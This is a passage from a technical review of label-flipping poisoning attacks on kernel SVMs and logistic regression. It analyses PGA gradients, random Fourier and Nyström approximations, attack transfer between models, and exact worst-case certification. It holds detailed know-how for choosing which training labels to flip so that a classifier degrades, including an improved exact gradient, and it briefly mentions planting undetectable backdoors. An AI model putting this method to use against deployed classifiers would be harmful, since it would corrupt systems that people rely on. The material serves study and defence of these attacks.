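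The approximation can still be poor. Setting the derivative of the original training objective to zero gives $\alpha_i=C/(1+e^{y'_if(x_i)})$, so the dual variable depends directly on the label. If the model classifies a point correctly with a score of 2, its dual variable is $0.12\,C$. Reversing the label raises this to $0.88\,C$ before the classifier changes, so the coefficient changes by exactly $C$, whereas the fixed-$\alpha$ formula predicts a change of $0.24\,C$. This initial change of $C$ is the same for every point, however confident the model was, but PGA's gradient gives very little weight to confident points.

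The alternative for logistic regression is to differentiate its optimality conditions, which are smooth. Mei and Zhu did this for an attacker who changes features. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* replaces the learner with those conditions for an attacker who chooses where to place new points with fixed labels.

The least-squares SVM uses the loss $(1-y_if(x_i))^2$, which also penalises points for being too far on the correct side. Zhao and colleagues call this the squared hinge loss, although it has no hinge. They reduce training to solving the linear system $(Q'+C^{-1}I)\,\alpha=\mathbf 1$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. For their objective, the coefficient of $I$ should be $1/(2C)$, so the printed system corresponds to half the stated $C$.

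For this learner the approximation is unnecessary. Write $c_i=\alpha_iy'_i$ for the coefficients of $w$. Since every label is $\pm1$, multiplying row $i$ of the system by $y'_i$ removes the labels from the matrix:

$$(K+C^{-1}I)\,c=y'.$$

The coefficients are a fixed matrix times the labels, so the attacker can invert that matrix once and know the exact effect of every flip. The effect of several flips is the sum of their individual effects. Neither the paper nor the thesis uses this, and both apply the fixed-$\alpha$ gradient here too.

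The shortcut can even get the direction of a score change wrong. A point with $y'_if(x_i)>1$ has a negative dual variable in a least-squares SVM. If the attacker flips such a point's label from negative to positive, the fixed-$\alpha$ formula predicts that its score will fall. In the exact solution, the score always rises, because the diagonal entries of $K(K+C^{-1}I)^{-1}$ are positive.

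## Attacking the Gaussian kernel through random Fourier features

Because the Gaussian kernel has no exact finite-dimensional feature map, Zhao and colleagues use random Fourier features to compute the cosine between $w$ and $w^*$ and the gradient of that cosine.

The substitution is reasonable, but it introduces an error that the attacker could avoid by using the score form of the gradient.

### Frequencies drawn from the kernel

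Rahimi and Recht introduced random Fourier features in 2007, in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, to speed up training. They estimated that a nonlinear SVM could take days to train on half a million examples, while linear learners trained quickly. They wanted an explicit, low-dimensional feature map so that a linear learner could replace a kernel learner.

Their starting point is Bochner's theorem, a classical result in harmonic analysis. It applies to continuous kernels that depend only on the difference $x-x'$. Such a function is a valid kernel exactly when it is the Fourier transform of a non-negative measure. If the kernel equals 1 at zero distance, the measure is a probability distribution $p(\omega)$ over frequencies, and

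$$K(x,x')=\mathbb E_{\omega\sim p}\big[\cos(\omega^\top(x-x'))\big].$$

The kernel value is thus an average, and an average can be estimated by sampling. Draw $q$ frequencies $\omega_1,\dots,\omega_q$ from $p$ and set

$$\phi_q(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt q}\big(\sin\omega_1^\top x,\;\cos\omega_1^\top x,\;\dots,\;\sin\omega_q^\top x,\;\cos\omega_q^\top x\big).$$

Since $\cos a\cos b+\sin a\sin b=\cos(a-b)$, the inner product of two mapped points is

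$$\langle\phi_q(x),\phi_q(x')\rangle=\frac1q\sum_{k=1}^q\cos(\omega_k^\top(x-x')),$$

which is the sample average. Its expected value is $K(x,x')$ for every $q$.

For $K(x,x')=\exp(-\gamma\|x-x'\|^2)$, the frequencies $\omega$ are drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance $2\gamma I$. This gives the right kernel because $\omega^\top(x-x')$ is then normal with mean zero and variance $2\gamma\|x-x'\|^2$, and the expected cosine of a mean-zero normal variable with variance $v$ is $e^{-v/2}$. A narrow kernel (large $\gamma$) needs high frequencies.

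In the four-point example, $\gamma=0.5$, so the frequencies are standard normal. Suppose the attacker draws only four frequencies, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.5. The estimate of the kernel at distance 1 is the average of $\cos0.2$, $\cos0.5$, $\cos0.9$ and $\cos1.5$.

| Distance | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel | 1 | 0.607 | 0.135 | 0.011 | 0.000 |
| Four frequencies | 1 | 0.637 | 0.061 | $-0.055$ | 0.086 |

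The estimate is exact at distance 0 because $\sin^2+\cos^2=1$. Unlike the Gaussian kernel, it can be negative and can increase with distance.

The attacker must use the same frequencies for $w$ and $w^*$. If the frequencies are drawn independently for each, the expected inner product of $\phi_q(x)$ and $\phi_q(x')$ is $K(x,0)K(x',0)$, which depends on how far the points are from the origin. When $x = x' = 1.5$, it is 0.105 instead of 1.

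### The missing factor

Zhao and colleagues (2017) print the feature map without the factor $1/\sqrt q$, as Yang, Li and colleagues did in *Nyström Method vs Random Fourier Features* (2012). Without this factor, the inner product of a point's feature vector with itself is $q$ instead of 1, so the 2017 paper's statement that inner products of feature vectors approximate $K$ is wrong as written.

For fixed dual variables, leaving out the factor multiplies both $w$ and $w^*$ by $\sqrt q$, and the cosine stays the same. Training is another matter. The unscaled map replaces $Q$ with $qQ$ in the dual problem. Substituting $\beta=q\alpha$ gives

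$$\tfrac12\alpha^\top(qQ)\alpha-\sum_i\alpha_i=\frac1q\Big(\tfrac12\beta^\top Q\beta-\sum_i\beta_i\Big),\qquad 0\le\beta_i\le qC.$$

This is the original problem with $C$ multiplied by $q$. An attacker who draws 100 frequencies and sets $C=1$ simulates a victim with $C=100$, which hardly regularises.

In the four-point example, suppose the attacker flips the label at 1 so that the SVM classifies the input 1.5 as positive. The real victim, with $C=1$, gives that input a score of 0.73. An SVM with $C=100$ fits all four labels in the contaminated set exactly and gives it 1.47, so an attacker who relied on that score would expect twice the real effect. Restoring the factor or dividing $C$ by $q$ corrects this error.

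The unscaled map does change the cosine once the bias is included. The 2017 paper appends a constant 1 to the feature vector, which gives the correct $K+1$ with the scaled map but $qK+1$ with the unscaled one, so the bias counts for $q$ times less relative to everything else. Zhao and colleagues do not report how many frequencies they drew. Their code may well have included the scaling factor, so this slip alone is no reason to discount their experiments.

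### How large the error is

Sutherland and Schneider (2015), in *On the Error of Random Fourier Features*, worked out the variance of a single estimated kernel value. For the Gaussian kernel and $q$ frequencies it is

$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{(1-K^2)^2}{2q}.$$

The error is therefore largest for points far apart, where $K$ is near 0. With $q=100$, the standard deviation for such points is $1/\sqrt{200}\approx0.07$, which is more than six times the true kernel value at distance 3 in the four-point example. At distance 1, the standard deviation is 0.045. Halving these errors requires four times as many frequencies.

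They also compared these features with a version that uses $\cos(\omega^\top x+b)$ with a random phase $b$ and no sines. At the time, all three machine learning libraries they knew of that implemented random Fourier features (scikit-learn, Shogun and JSAT) used this second version, although for the Gaussian kernel it always has a higher variance at the same number of coordinates. It also gets the length of each mapped point slightly wrong, which is a drawback for an attacker measuring angles.

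For a guarantee, Rahimi and Recht start from a bound for one pair of points: the probability of an error of at least $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-q\varepsilon^2/2}$. They extend it to every pair in a region at once. Sutherland and Schneider improved the constant in front from 256 to 66, so that

$$\Pr\Big[\max_{x,x'}\big|\langle\phi_q(x),\phi_q(x')\rangle-K(x,x')\big|\ge\varepsilon\Big]\le66\Big(\frac{\sigma_p\ell}{\varepsilon}\Big)^2\exp\Big(-\frac{q\varepsilon^2}{4(d+2)}\Big).$$

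Here $d$ is the number of input features, $\ell$ is the diameter of the region and $\sigma_p^2=2d\gamma$. The bound holds when $\varepsilon\le\sigma_p\ell$. On the example's interval from 0 to 4, about 17,500 frequencies are enough by this bound to be 95% sure that no error exceeds 0.1, compared with about 19,100 using the old constant.

An attacker needs far fewer frequencies, because the approximation only has to be accurate at the points the attacker has. The four training points have four nonzero distances, and applying the one-pair bound to each gives a requirement of about 1,000 frequencies. The variance formula suggests that about 300 would be enough. For 1,000 training points, which form about half a million pairs, the one-pair bound gives roughly 3,400 frequencies, regardless of the number of input features. *The Error Probability of Random Fourier Features is Dimensionality Independent*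 (2017) gives a bound for a whole region that also doesn't depend on $d$. To avoid worst-case bounds, an attacker could use the method in *Error Estimation for Random Fourier Features* (2023), which estimates a limit on the largest error from the data.

Other random maps will not do much better. Mahabadi, Silwal and Wagner (2026) prove in *Random Fourier Features in Near-Linear Time* that any random map that, with high probability, has error at most $\varepsilon$ on each pair of points takes time of order at least $1/\varepsilon^2$ to compute, up to a logarithmic factor. Their proof uses points so far apart that the kernel matrix is almost the identity. A matrix that close to the identity must have high rank, so the map needs many coordinates.

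### From kernel values to flips

The error affects the lengths and inner products of $w$ and $w^*$, and it can also affect the dual variables if the attacker trains on the features. The 2017 paper doesn't make clear whether its attacker does this. It writes the dual with inner products of feature vectors, but adds that in practice one usually replaces them with the kernel function.

Even four frequencies are enough for the integrity attack on the input 1.5. In the next table, the labels start clean and all training uses the random Fourier features.

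| Label | Exact gradient | Gradient with four frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| At 0 | 0.066 | 0.067 |
| At 1 | 0.643 | 0.492 |
| At 3 | $-0.535$ | $-0.415$ |
| At 4 | $-0.174$ | $-0.144$ |

All the signs and the order are correct, though the sign for the label at 0 is partly luck. To first order, with exact dual variables and $q=100$, that entry has a standard deviation of 0.046, so about one in thirteen draws of the frequencies gives it the wrong sign. The label at 1 leads by so much that a different draw would almost never change the best flip.

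The cosine is more accurate than the quantities it is computed from. At $q=100$, the squared length of the clean weight vector is $2.64\pm0.19$, while the cosine with $\phi(1.5)$ is $-0.363\pm0.018$. An error that inflates the target's score also tends to inflate the length of $w$, so the two errors partly cancel in the cosine.

For the availability attack, the choice between flipping the label at 1 and flipping the label at 0 is closer, and it depends on where the dual variables come from. The table gives the utility $U$ after each flip, where higher is better for the attacker.

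| Label flipped | Exact kernel throughout | Exact training, cosine from four frequencies | Training and cosine from four frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 1 | $-0.504$ | $-0.518$ | $-0.577$ |
| At 0 | $-0.577$ | $-0.612$ | $-0.563$ |

An attacker who trains with the exact kernel and uses the features only for the cosine picks the right flip, but an attacker who also trains on the features picks the wrong one. The features distort the clean solution to $\alpha\approx(0.651,\,0.585,\,0.585,\,0.651)$, which makes the outer points appear more influential than the inner ones, when the reverse is true.

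If the victim trains with the exact kernel, as most SVM software does, the attacker should therefore do the same. Published theory gives little assurance that random features will produce similar scores. Sutherland and Schneider bound how far an SVM's score can move when features replace the kernel, but their bound gets worse as the training set grows, and they call it very loose. For the four points, with $C=1$ and every kernel value accurate to within 0.1, the bound allows a score to move by about 8, while the training points have scores of only $\pm1$.

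Rahimi and Recht's experiments show more clearly when the features fail. They trained a simple least-squares classifier on the features. On a census data set, 500 frequencies gave 14.9% error in 9 seconds, against 15.1% in 7 minutes for an exact SVM. On a forest-cover data set, 5,000 frequencies still left 11.6% error, against 2.2% for the exact SVM. They explain that Fourier features suit problems where the classifier can interpolate smoothly, and do worse where it has to memorise individual points. Label flips probably push a problem towards memorisation, since a Gaussian SVM can bend its boundary around single flipped points. If so, a simulation that looks accurate on clean data may be less accurate on poisoned data.

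A victim might also train on random Fourier features to save time. An attacker who knows the frequencies then knows the exact finite-dimensional feature map the victim uses. The attack is much stronger if the attacker can choose the frequencies. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that whoever controls the random draw can hide a backdoor without changing the training data.

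### A gradient that uses only kernel values

The attacker can avoid all of this error by computing every term in the score form of the gradient from kernel values. The method below is new rather than taken from Zhao and colleagues, though each step is routine.

Suppose the attacker trains $w^*$ with the victim's kernel on examples $u_1,\dots,u_m$ with desired labels $t_j$, and gets dual variables $\beta_j$. Then $w^*=\sum_j\beta_jt_j\phi(u_j)$, the objective model's score is

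$$f^*(x)=\sum_j\beta_jt_jK(u_j,x),$$

and the three quantities in the cosine become

$$\langle w,w^*\rangle=\sum_i\alpha_iy'_if^*(x_i),\qquad\|w\|^2=\sum_i\alpha_iy'_if(x_i),\qquad\|w^*\|^2=\sum_j\beta_jt_jf^*(u_j).$$

The attacker puts these into the gradient with $\alpha$ held fixed:

$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial z_i}=-2y_i\alpha_i\left[\frac{f^*(x_i)}{\|w\|\,\|w^*\|}-\frac{U\,f(x_i)}{\|w\|^2}\right].$$

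The only approximation left is the fixed $\alpha$.

For the label at 1 in the example, $w^*=\phi(1.5)$ has length 1 and $f^*(1)=K(1.5,1)=0.8825$. The clean classifier has $\alpha_1=0.793$, $f(1)=-1$, $\|w\|=1.625$ and $U=-0.363$. The bracketed term is $0.543-0.138=0.405$. Multiplying it by $2\times0.793$ gives 0.643, the exact entry in the gradient table above.

The same formula covers polynomial kernels, without their long explicit feature vectors, and an SVM with an absorbed bias, if the attacker uses $K+1$.

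Two years before the 2017 paper, Xiao and colleagues computed the angle between two SVMs from kernel values in the alfa-tilt attack. Their formula compares classifiers trained on the same points, so the only extension needed is to let $w^*$ be a sum over other points.

For a demonstration in two dimensions, Zhao and colleagues set the objective model arbitrarily instead of training it. An attacker who chooses an arbitrary rule can still use the kernel formula. The Gaussian kernel matrix $K$ of distinct points is invertible, so for any desired scores $g_i$ at the training points, some weight vector produces them exactly. The shortest such vector has squared length $g^\top K^{-1}g$. The attacker uses $g_i$ in place of $f^*(x_i)$ without training a second model. This method ignores any test inputs outside the training set, so it is better suited to reshaping the whole classifier than to attacking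 a few targets.

### Time and memory

The features still have an advantage when the training set is very large. With $n$ training points and $d$ input features, the main requirements are:

| | Kernel values | $q$ Fourier frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| One-off computation | about $n^2d$ | about $nqd$ |
| Numbers to store | $n^2$ | $2nq$ |
| Multiplications for all the victim's scores | up to $n^2$ | about $4nq$ |
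| Standard deviation of a kernel value | 0 | up to $1/\sqrt{2q}$ |

The third row overstates the work needed with kernel values, because a dual solver already tracks the scores of the training points to decide when to stop. The scores $f^*(x_i)$ don't change during the attack, so the attacker computes them once. The exact gradient then takes only a few operations per label after each retraining.

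Fourier features use less memory than the exact kernel matrix when $q$ is below $n/2$. Spambase has 4,601 points, so its kernel matrix takes 169 megabytes at eight bytes per number, while 1,000 frequencies take 74. The kernel matrix for W8a, with 10,000 points, takes 800 megabytes. Both matrices fit in an ordinary computer's memory, so memory limits did not require the approximation for these data sets. For 1,000 training points, guaranteeing that every approximate kernel value is within 0.1 of the exact one takes 3,400 frequencies, which would use almost seven times as much memory as the exact matrix.

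At a million points, the advantage shifts to random Fourier features. *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet. A full kernel matrix for these images would take about 13 terabytes, while the features take about 20 gigabytes with 1,000 frequencies. A solver can avoid storing the matrix by recomputing rows as needed, but this slows each retraining.

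Mahabadi and colleagues prove that Fastfood, a structured version of random Fourier features, computes the features for $q$ frequencies in time proportional to $(d+q)\log d$ instead of $qd$, with almost the same control of the error. That helps with high-dimensional inputs such as images, but it doesn't reduce the number of frequencies.

### Nyström features

An attacker who needs a finite map can also build one from the data. The Nyström method picks $m$ of the training points as landmarks and describes every input by its kernel values with them. If $K_{mm}$ is the kernel matrix of the landmarks and $k(x)$ is the vector of kernel values between $x$ and the landmarks, the features are $K_{mm}^{-1/2}k(x)$, and the approximate kernel is

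$$\hat K(x,x')=k(x)^\top K_{mm}^{-1}k(x').$$

This equals the true kernel whenever $x$ or $x'$ is a landmark. If every training point is a landmark, the map has $n$ coordinates and reproduces the whole kernel matrix exactly. So some finite-dimensional map always reproduces the Gaussian kernel on a given finite data set, although none reproduces it everywhere. Adding the attacker's own examples $u_j$ to the landmarks makes $w^*$ exact too.

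With fewer landmarks, the result depends on which points the attacker picks. If the attacker picks the points at 1 and 3 in the four-point example, every kernel value involving either point is exact, but the approximate kernel value of the point at 0 with itself is 0.37 instead of 1. Training on these features gives $\alpha\approx(1,\,0.468,\,0.468,\,1)$, whereas the exact solution is $(0.528,\,0.793,\,0.793,\,0.528)$. The order of influence is reversed, as it was with the four frequencies.

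*On the Low Rank Theory of Data Shapley* (2026) reports a related problem on a larger scale. Data Shapley scores each training point by how much it contributes to a model, which is close to what an attacker choosing flips wants to know. In an experiment with 2,000 samples, five ways of choosing the landmarks differed less in kernel error as landmarks were added, but differed more in how they scored and ranked the data points. A small kernel error is therefore weak evidence that the ranking is right.

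Much of the case for Nyström features over Fourier features rests on work by Yang and colleagues. They prove that the extra error from the approximation shrinks like $1/m$ with Nyström features if the kernel matrix has a few large eigenvalues and a clear gap below them, compared with $1/\sqrt m$ in the earlier bound for Fourier features. In their experiments, Nyström features did better on all six real data sets. On an artificial one, 100 landmarks gave perfect predictions, while 100 frequencies did little better than guessing. A later analysis, *Stochastic Nonlinear Control via Finite-dimensional Spectral Dynamic Embedding* (2023), finds the same $1/m$ and $1/\sqrt m$ rates in a control problem.

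They gave both methods the same number of samples, which the blog post *Nystrom vs Random Feature Maps* (2014) calls unfair. Nyström features require inverting an $m\times m$ matrix, so an attacker could use more frequencies than landmarks for the same amount of computation. *Results, challenges and new steps on RBF approximation and computation* (2026) gives the computation as order $nm+m^3$ for Nyström features and $nq$ for Fourier features, so the objection matters most when $m$ is large.

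Recent comparisons of Nyström and random Fourier features are mixed. Fang and colleagues got better detection with less computation from Nyström features, but they chose the landmarks specially for their task. In *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025), which tests whether two samples come from the same distribution, the two methods performed about equally well. *Bernstein-Schur Kernels* (2026) found that the number of landmarks needed rose steeply with the input dimension and exceeded 350, the largest number tested, from 20 dimensions onwards. In its test on handwritten digits, which have 64 input features, Nyström and Gaussian Fourier features both needed about 512 samples to match the exact kernel's accuracy.

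None of these experiments involved poisoned labels. For an attacker, the advantage of Nyström features over random frequencies is that the landmarks can be chosen to include the points that matter most to the attack, such as the target inputs and the training points whose labels are most likely to be flipped.

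## How well the attacks worked and how they carried over to other models

Zhao and colleagues tested PGA on five public data sets: Wine (130 points, 14 features), Australian (690 points, 14 features), Spambase (4,601 points, 57 features), Skin (5,000 points, 3 features) and W8a (10,000 points, 300 features). They attacked a linear SVM, logistic regression, a least-squares SVM, and SVMs with polynomial and Gaussian kernels. Each PGA result is the best of 50 runs, so the results apply to an attacker who can repeat the search many times.

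### Comparison with random flips and ALFA

In a two-dimensional demonstration with 100 training points, the attacker could bring each of the five models very close to the objective model by flipping 20 labels. PGA flipped mostly the same points for all five, which suggested to Zhao and colleagues that an attack on one model would also work on another.

In availability attacks on a linear SVM, PGA did much more damage than ALFA or the best of 50 random sets of label flips. On W8a, flipping 30% of the labels reduced the SVM's accuracy from 90% to 30%.

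These accuracies are for the training set, scored against the original labels, so they don't directly show how the poisoned classifier would treat new inputs. They also need a different baseline from test accuracy, because a classifier that memorised the contaminated labels would score 70% after 30% of the labels were flipped. The result on W8a is far below that. At least 40% of the training points kept their correct labels and were still misclassified, so the flips must have moved the boundary a long way. In 2015, Xiao and colleagues found errors close to 50% on separate test sets after 20% of the labels were flipped, so heavy damage on new inputs is plausible here too.

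Zhao and colleagues also report that PGA scales much better than ALFA, but they give no running times. They attribute this to less computation in each iteration and the speed of LIBLINEAR.

This advantage may come mostly from the software. Sorting solves ALFA's linear program, so each round amounts to ordinary SVM training on $n$ points, which PGA also does in each iteration. ALFA converges in a few rounds, and the attacker doesn't have to repeat it 50 times.

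### Attacks through a substitute model

To test attacks by someone who doesn't know the victim's model, Zhao and colleagues used each of their five models as a substitute for it. The victims were the same five models plus a decision tree, naive Bayes and $k$-nearest neighbours, which classifies an input by the labels of the closest training points. The attacker could change up to 30% of the labels. The table gives the accuracy of the three SVM victims, and lower accuracy means more damage.

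| Data set | Attack built for | Linear victim | Polynomial victim | Gaussian victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | Linear SVM | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Australian | Polynomial SVM | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Australian | Gaussian SVM | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Spambase | Linear SVM | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Spambase | Polynomial SVM | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Spambase | Gaussian SVM | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
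| Skin | Linear SVM | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Skin | Polynomial SVM | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| Skin | Gaussian SVM | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.38 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that attacks built for linear models carry over well to both linear and nonlinear victims, while attacks built for nonlinear models carry over badly to linear ones. On Skin, their main example, the attack built for the Gaussian kernel cuts the Gaussian victim to 0.38 but leaves the linear SVM at 0.94. They don't propose a cause for this pattern.

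They report no clean accuracies for these victim models, but Vasu and colleagues later trained logistic regression on the same data sets and found clean error rates of 12% on Australian, 7% on Spambase and 8% on Skin. By that standard, a linear SVM with 0.94 accuracy on Skin is undamaged. It misclassifies at most 6% of the points although 30% of its labels are wrong, so it still assigns at least four fifths of the flipped points to their original class.

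The results for $k$-nearest neighbours are probably an artefact of scoring on the training set. This victim's accuracy is 0.70 under all five attacks on Australian, and between 0.69 and 0.75 on the other two data sets. Zhao and colleagues used MATLAB's default settings, which use a single neighbour. The nearest neighbour of a training point is the point itself, so the classifier returns the contaminated label and scores about 0.70 whichever labels the attacker flips. Zhao and colleagues read the similar scores on Australian and Skin as similar transferability, but this victim's scores give no information about the attacks.

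A Gaussian SVM flexible enough to memorise its labels would also score 0.70. The attack built for the linear SVM lowers the attacked Gaussian SVM's score well below 0.70 on all three data sets, so the damage extends to points whose labels the attacker did not change. The attack built for logistic regression lowers the score below 0.70 on Australian and, narrowly, on Spambase, but leaves it at 0.78 on Skin.

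### When another model's attack does more damage

The attack built for the victim's own kernel is not always the strongest, even though an attacker who knows the victim's model should do at least as well as one who has to guess. On Australian, the attack built for the linear SVM lowers the Gaussian victim to 0.49, while the attack built for the Gaussian kernel lowers it only to 0.55. On Spambase, the polynomial attack leaves the polynomial victim at 0.76, while the linear attack lowers it to 0.62.

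With five models and three data sets, the substitute matches the victim in 15 cases. In seven of them, an attack built for one of the other four models did more damage. All the attacks had the same budget and training points, so in those seven cases PGA did not find the most harmful set of flips.

Zhao and colleagues don't discuss why. One possible reason is that PGA maximises the cosine with $w^*$ while the table measures accuracy, and the flips with the best cosine need not cause the most errors. The search may also fail to find the flips with the best cosine. On the four points, a single run often kept whichever flip it started with, and 50 random starts may be too few for thousands of labels.

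The fixed-$\alpha$ gradient could contribute because it is zero for reserve points. The results on Skin are weak evidence for this. The attack built for the least-squares SVM, which has no set of reserve points, lowered the linear SVM to 0.46, while the linear SVM's own attack lowered it only to 0.56. However, logistic regression has no reserve points either, and its attack did no better than the linear SVM's.

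The random Fourier features are a weaker explanation. They may have hurt the Gaussian attack on Australian, but the largest shortfall is in the polynomial attack on Spambase, and the polynomial kernel doesn't need them because it has an exact finite feature map. The Gaussian attack was also the strongest of the five against its own victim on Spambase and Skin. Rerunning the Gaussian attack with exact kernel values would show how much the approximation matters.

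### The asymmetry on four points

The four-point example shows how flips can ruin a Gaussian SVM and leave a linear one unaffected. The attacker now has two flips, $C$ stays at 1, and there is a second victim, a linear SVM with a separate bias. Without an attack, both victims classify all four points correctly.

Suppose the attacker flips the labels of the two inner points, 1 and 3. All four dual variables of the Gaussian SVM rise to 1, and its scores at 0, 1, 3 and 4 become $-0.40$, $+0.27$, $-0.27$ and $+0.40$, so it misclassifies both inner points relative to their original labels. The linear SVM learns $f(x)=0.5(x-2)$, with scores of $-1$, $-0.5$, $+0.5$ and $+1$, and still matches all four original labels.

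Flipping the two outer labels instead costs the Gaussian SVM the two outer points. The linear SVM learns $f(x)=-0.5(x-2)$ and gets all four wrong.

| Labels flipped | Gaussian victim, correct points | Linear victim, correct points |
|---|---|---|
| At 1 and 3 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| At 0 and 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

An attacker with a linear substitute would choose the outer pair, which also harms the Gaussian victim. An attacker with a Gaussian substitute has no reason to prefer the outer pair, because all six possible pairs make the Gaussian SVM lose two points and turn its weight vector by 90°. That attacker might well pick the inner pair.

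The Gaussian SVM can bend its boundary around flipped labels anywhere, while a straight boundary moves only if the flips push it in a consistent direction. Something similar may explain the results on Skin, though four points can't establish that. The example also fits Zhao and colleagues' observation that most of the points PGA flipped in their two-dimensional demonstration were extreme.

### Later label-flipping attacks

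Vasu and colleagues reran PGA in 2021 as a baseline for their own attack, which uses the gradients of a boosted-tree model to narrow the search. Against logistic regression with 30% flips, their PGA runs produced errors of 31% on Australian, 38% on Spambase and 39% on Skin. The 2017 figures were 47%, 52% and 41%. PGA still did serious damage in these runs, but less than first reported, with only a small difference on Skin. Taking the best of 50 runs may account for some of the gap.

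The new attack produced higher errors than PGA on all six of their data sets at that budget, between 45% and 55%. It was also faster, taking 21 seconds per iteration compared with 193 for PGA. They attribute PGA's slowness partly to matrix multiplication in the gradient. But the fixed-$\alpha$ gradient for a linear victim needs only one inner product per training point, so a better implementation could probably close much of that gap.

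Their transfer experiment also used a 30% budget, with five models as both substitutes and victims. Two odd results from 2017 appeared again. On Skin, the attack built for an SVM slightly lowered logistic regression's error, from 8.3% to 7.6%. On Australian, the attack built for logistic regression raised the SVM's error to 48%, while the SVM's own attack raised it to 42%. In 14 of the 25 cases where the substitute matched the victim, another model's attack did more damage than the matching one, though often by very little.

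Vasu and colleagues don't name the SVM's kernel, so their results are uncertain evidence about the Gaussian case. Their table may also have the same scoring problem as the 2017 one. They describe a validation set, but LightGBM, a flexible boosted-tree learner, has an error between 28% and 33% in 24 of 25 entries. A model that fitted the flipped labels exactly would have about that error if it were computed on the training points.

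### Injected points transfer differently

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* is the most careful transfer study confirmed to use a Gaussian kernel. Demontis and colleagues injected points into the training data and optimised their positions. They measured errors on separate test sets and averaged them over ten runs. The tasks were to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, with 500 clean training images, and to recognise one person among photographs of six people, with 300. The table gives the test error in percent for weakly regularised SVMs when 20% of the training data were poison points, which the attacker computed on a separate sample of data.

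| Poison points built for | Digits, linear victim | Digits, Gaussian victim | Faces, linear victim | Faces, Gaussian victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 4 | 3 | 14 | 14 |
| Linear SVM | 29 | 15 | 47 | 30 |
| Gaussian SVM | 37 | 42 | 40 | 44 |

Points built for the Gaussian SVM severely damage the linear one, and on digits they damage it more than points built for a linear SVM do. Points built for the linear SVM do much less damage to the Gaussian one. The 2017 advice to use a linear substitute therefore doesn't extend to injected points, at least for these SVMs.

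Demontis and colleagues explain transfer by comparing gradients. Let $g$ be the gradient of the victim's validation loss with respect to the position of a poison point, and $\hat g$ the same gradient for the substitute. If the attacker moves the point a short distance $\varepsilon$ along $\hat g$, the victim's loss rises by about

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g^\top g}{\|\hat g\|},$$

compared with $\varepsilon\|g\|$ for an attacker who knows the victim. The ratio of the two is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. In their digit experiments, this cosine had a correlation of 0.65 with how similar the two attackers' changes to the images were. Its correlation with the relative damage was only 0.31, so it predicts the form of the attack better than its success.

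They found that the best substitute is usually regularised about as strongly as the victim. Regularisation also protected the victim. On digits, a Gaussian SVM with $C=1$ never exceeded 14% error, even when the attacker knew the model, but with $C=100$ the error reached 42%. Zhao and colleagues state $C=1$ for their two-dimensional demonstration but give no value for the transfer experiment, so differences in regularisation could explain some of their results.

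In this study too, attacks built on a substitute model sometimes did more damage than attacks built on the victim itself. Poison images built for strongly regularised logistic regression gave the weakly regularised linear SVM an error of 40%, against 34% for an attacker with full knowledge. Demontis and colleagues explain that a smoother substitute can lead the search to better local optima. This explanation could also apply to the seven cases in the 2017 table, but label flips are large, discrete changes, and the gradient argument covers only small ones.

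### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests of label flipping do not repeat the 2017 transfer table, and their results vary widely. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), flipping 20% of the labels reduced a linear SVM's test accuracy by about 5 percentage points on handwritten digits and 6 on images of clothing. *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025) reports that an SVM's accuracy hardly changed until more than 60% of the labels were flipped. Random flips at that rate would leave most labels wrong in a two-class task, so this result presumably comes from a task with many classes. It is therefore little evidence that a two-class detector would withstand flips chosen by an attacker.

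*Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* includes a more relevant test. The attacker trains a linear classifier on 500 points that form two interlocking crescents, then flips the labels of the points furthest from its boundary. The victim is a Gaussian SVM with $C=10$ and $\gamma=1$. The SVM's final accuracy on clean test data falls from 97% to 90% with 10% of labels flipped, 77% with 20% and 72% with 25%. Flips chosen with a linear model can therefore reduce a Gaussian SVM's accuracy on new inputs, as the 2017 results suggested. The experiment doesn't include a matching set of flips chosen with the Gaussian kernel, so it can't show whether the linear substitute was the better choice.

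A second experiment in that paper uses film reviews. The attacker picks influential reviews with RoBERTa, a neural language model, and flips their labels. With 40% of the labels flipped, RoBERTa's accuracy drops from 91% to 77%, but a Gaussian SVM trained on features extracted from RoBERTa drops only to 86%. Part of this resilience may come from the SVM's features, which appear to have been extracted from a copy of RoBERTa fine-tuned on the clean labels.

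## Computing the worst possible label flips exactly

Every label-flipping attack described so far is a search that can miss the most damaging flips. In seven of the fifteen cases where Zhao and colleagues' attacker knew the victim's model, flips chosen for some other model did more damage. Testing a classifier against these attacks therefore shows a defender how much damage they do, but not how much the worst possible flips could do. Finding the worst case requires solving the attacker's bilevel problem and proving that no better solution exists.

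*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch et al., 2024) computes the worst possible label flips exactly for kernel SVMs. Its method, LabelCert, takes one input and a budget of $B$ flips. It returns either a set of flips within the budget that changes the prediction or a certificate, which is a proof that no such set exists.

### Training as a set of constraints

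Suppose the clean classifier gives the input $x$ a score of $f_0(x)$. The attacker wants the labels that push this score as far as possible towards the other class:

$$\min_{y',\,\alpha}\;\operatorname{sign}(f_0(x))\sum_i\alpha_iy'_iK(x_i,x).$$

Here $y'$ differs from the original labels in at most $B$ places, and $\alpha$ solves the SVM's dual problem for $y'$. If the minimum is positive, flipping up to $B$ labels cannot change the prediction.

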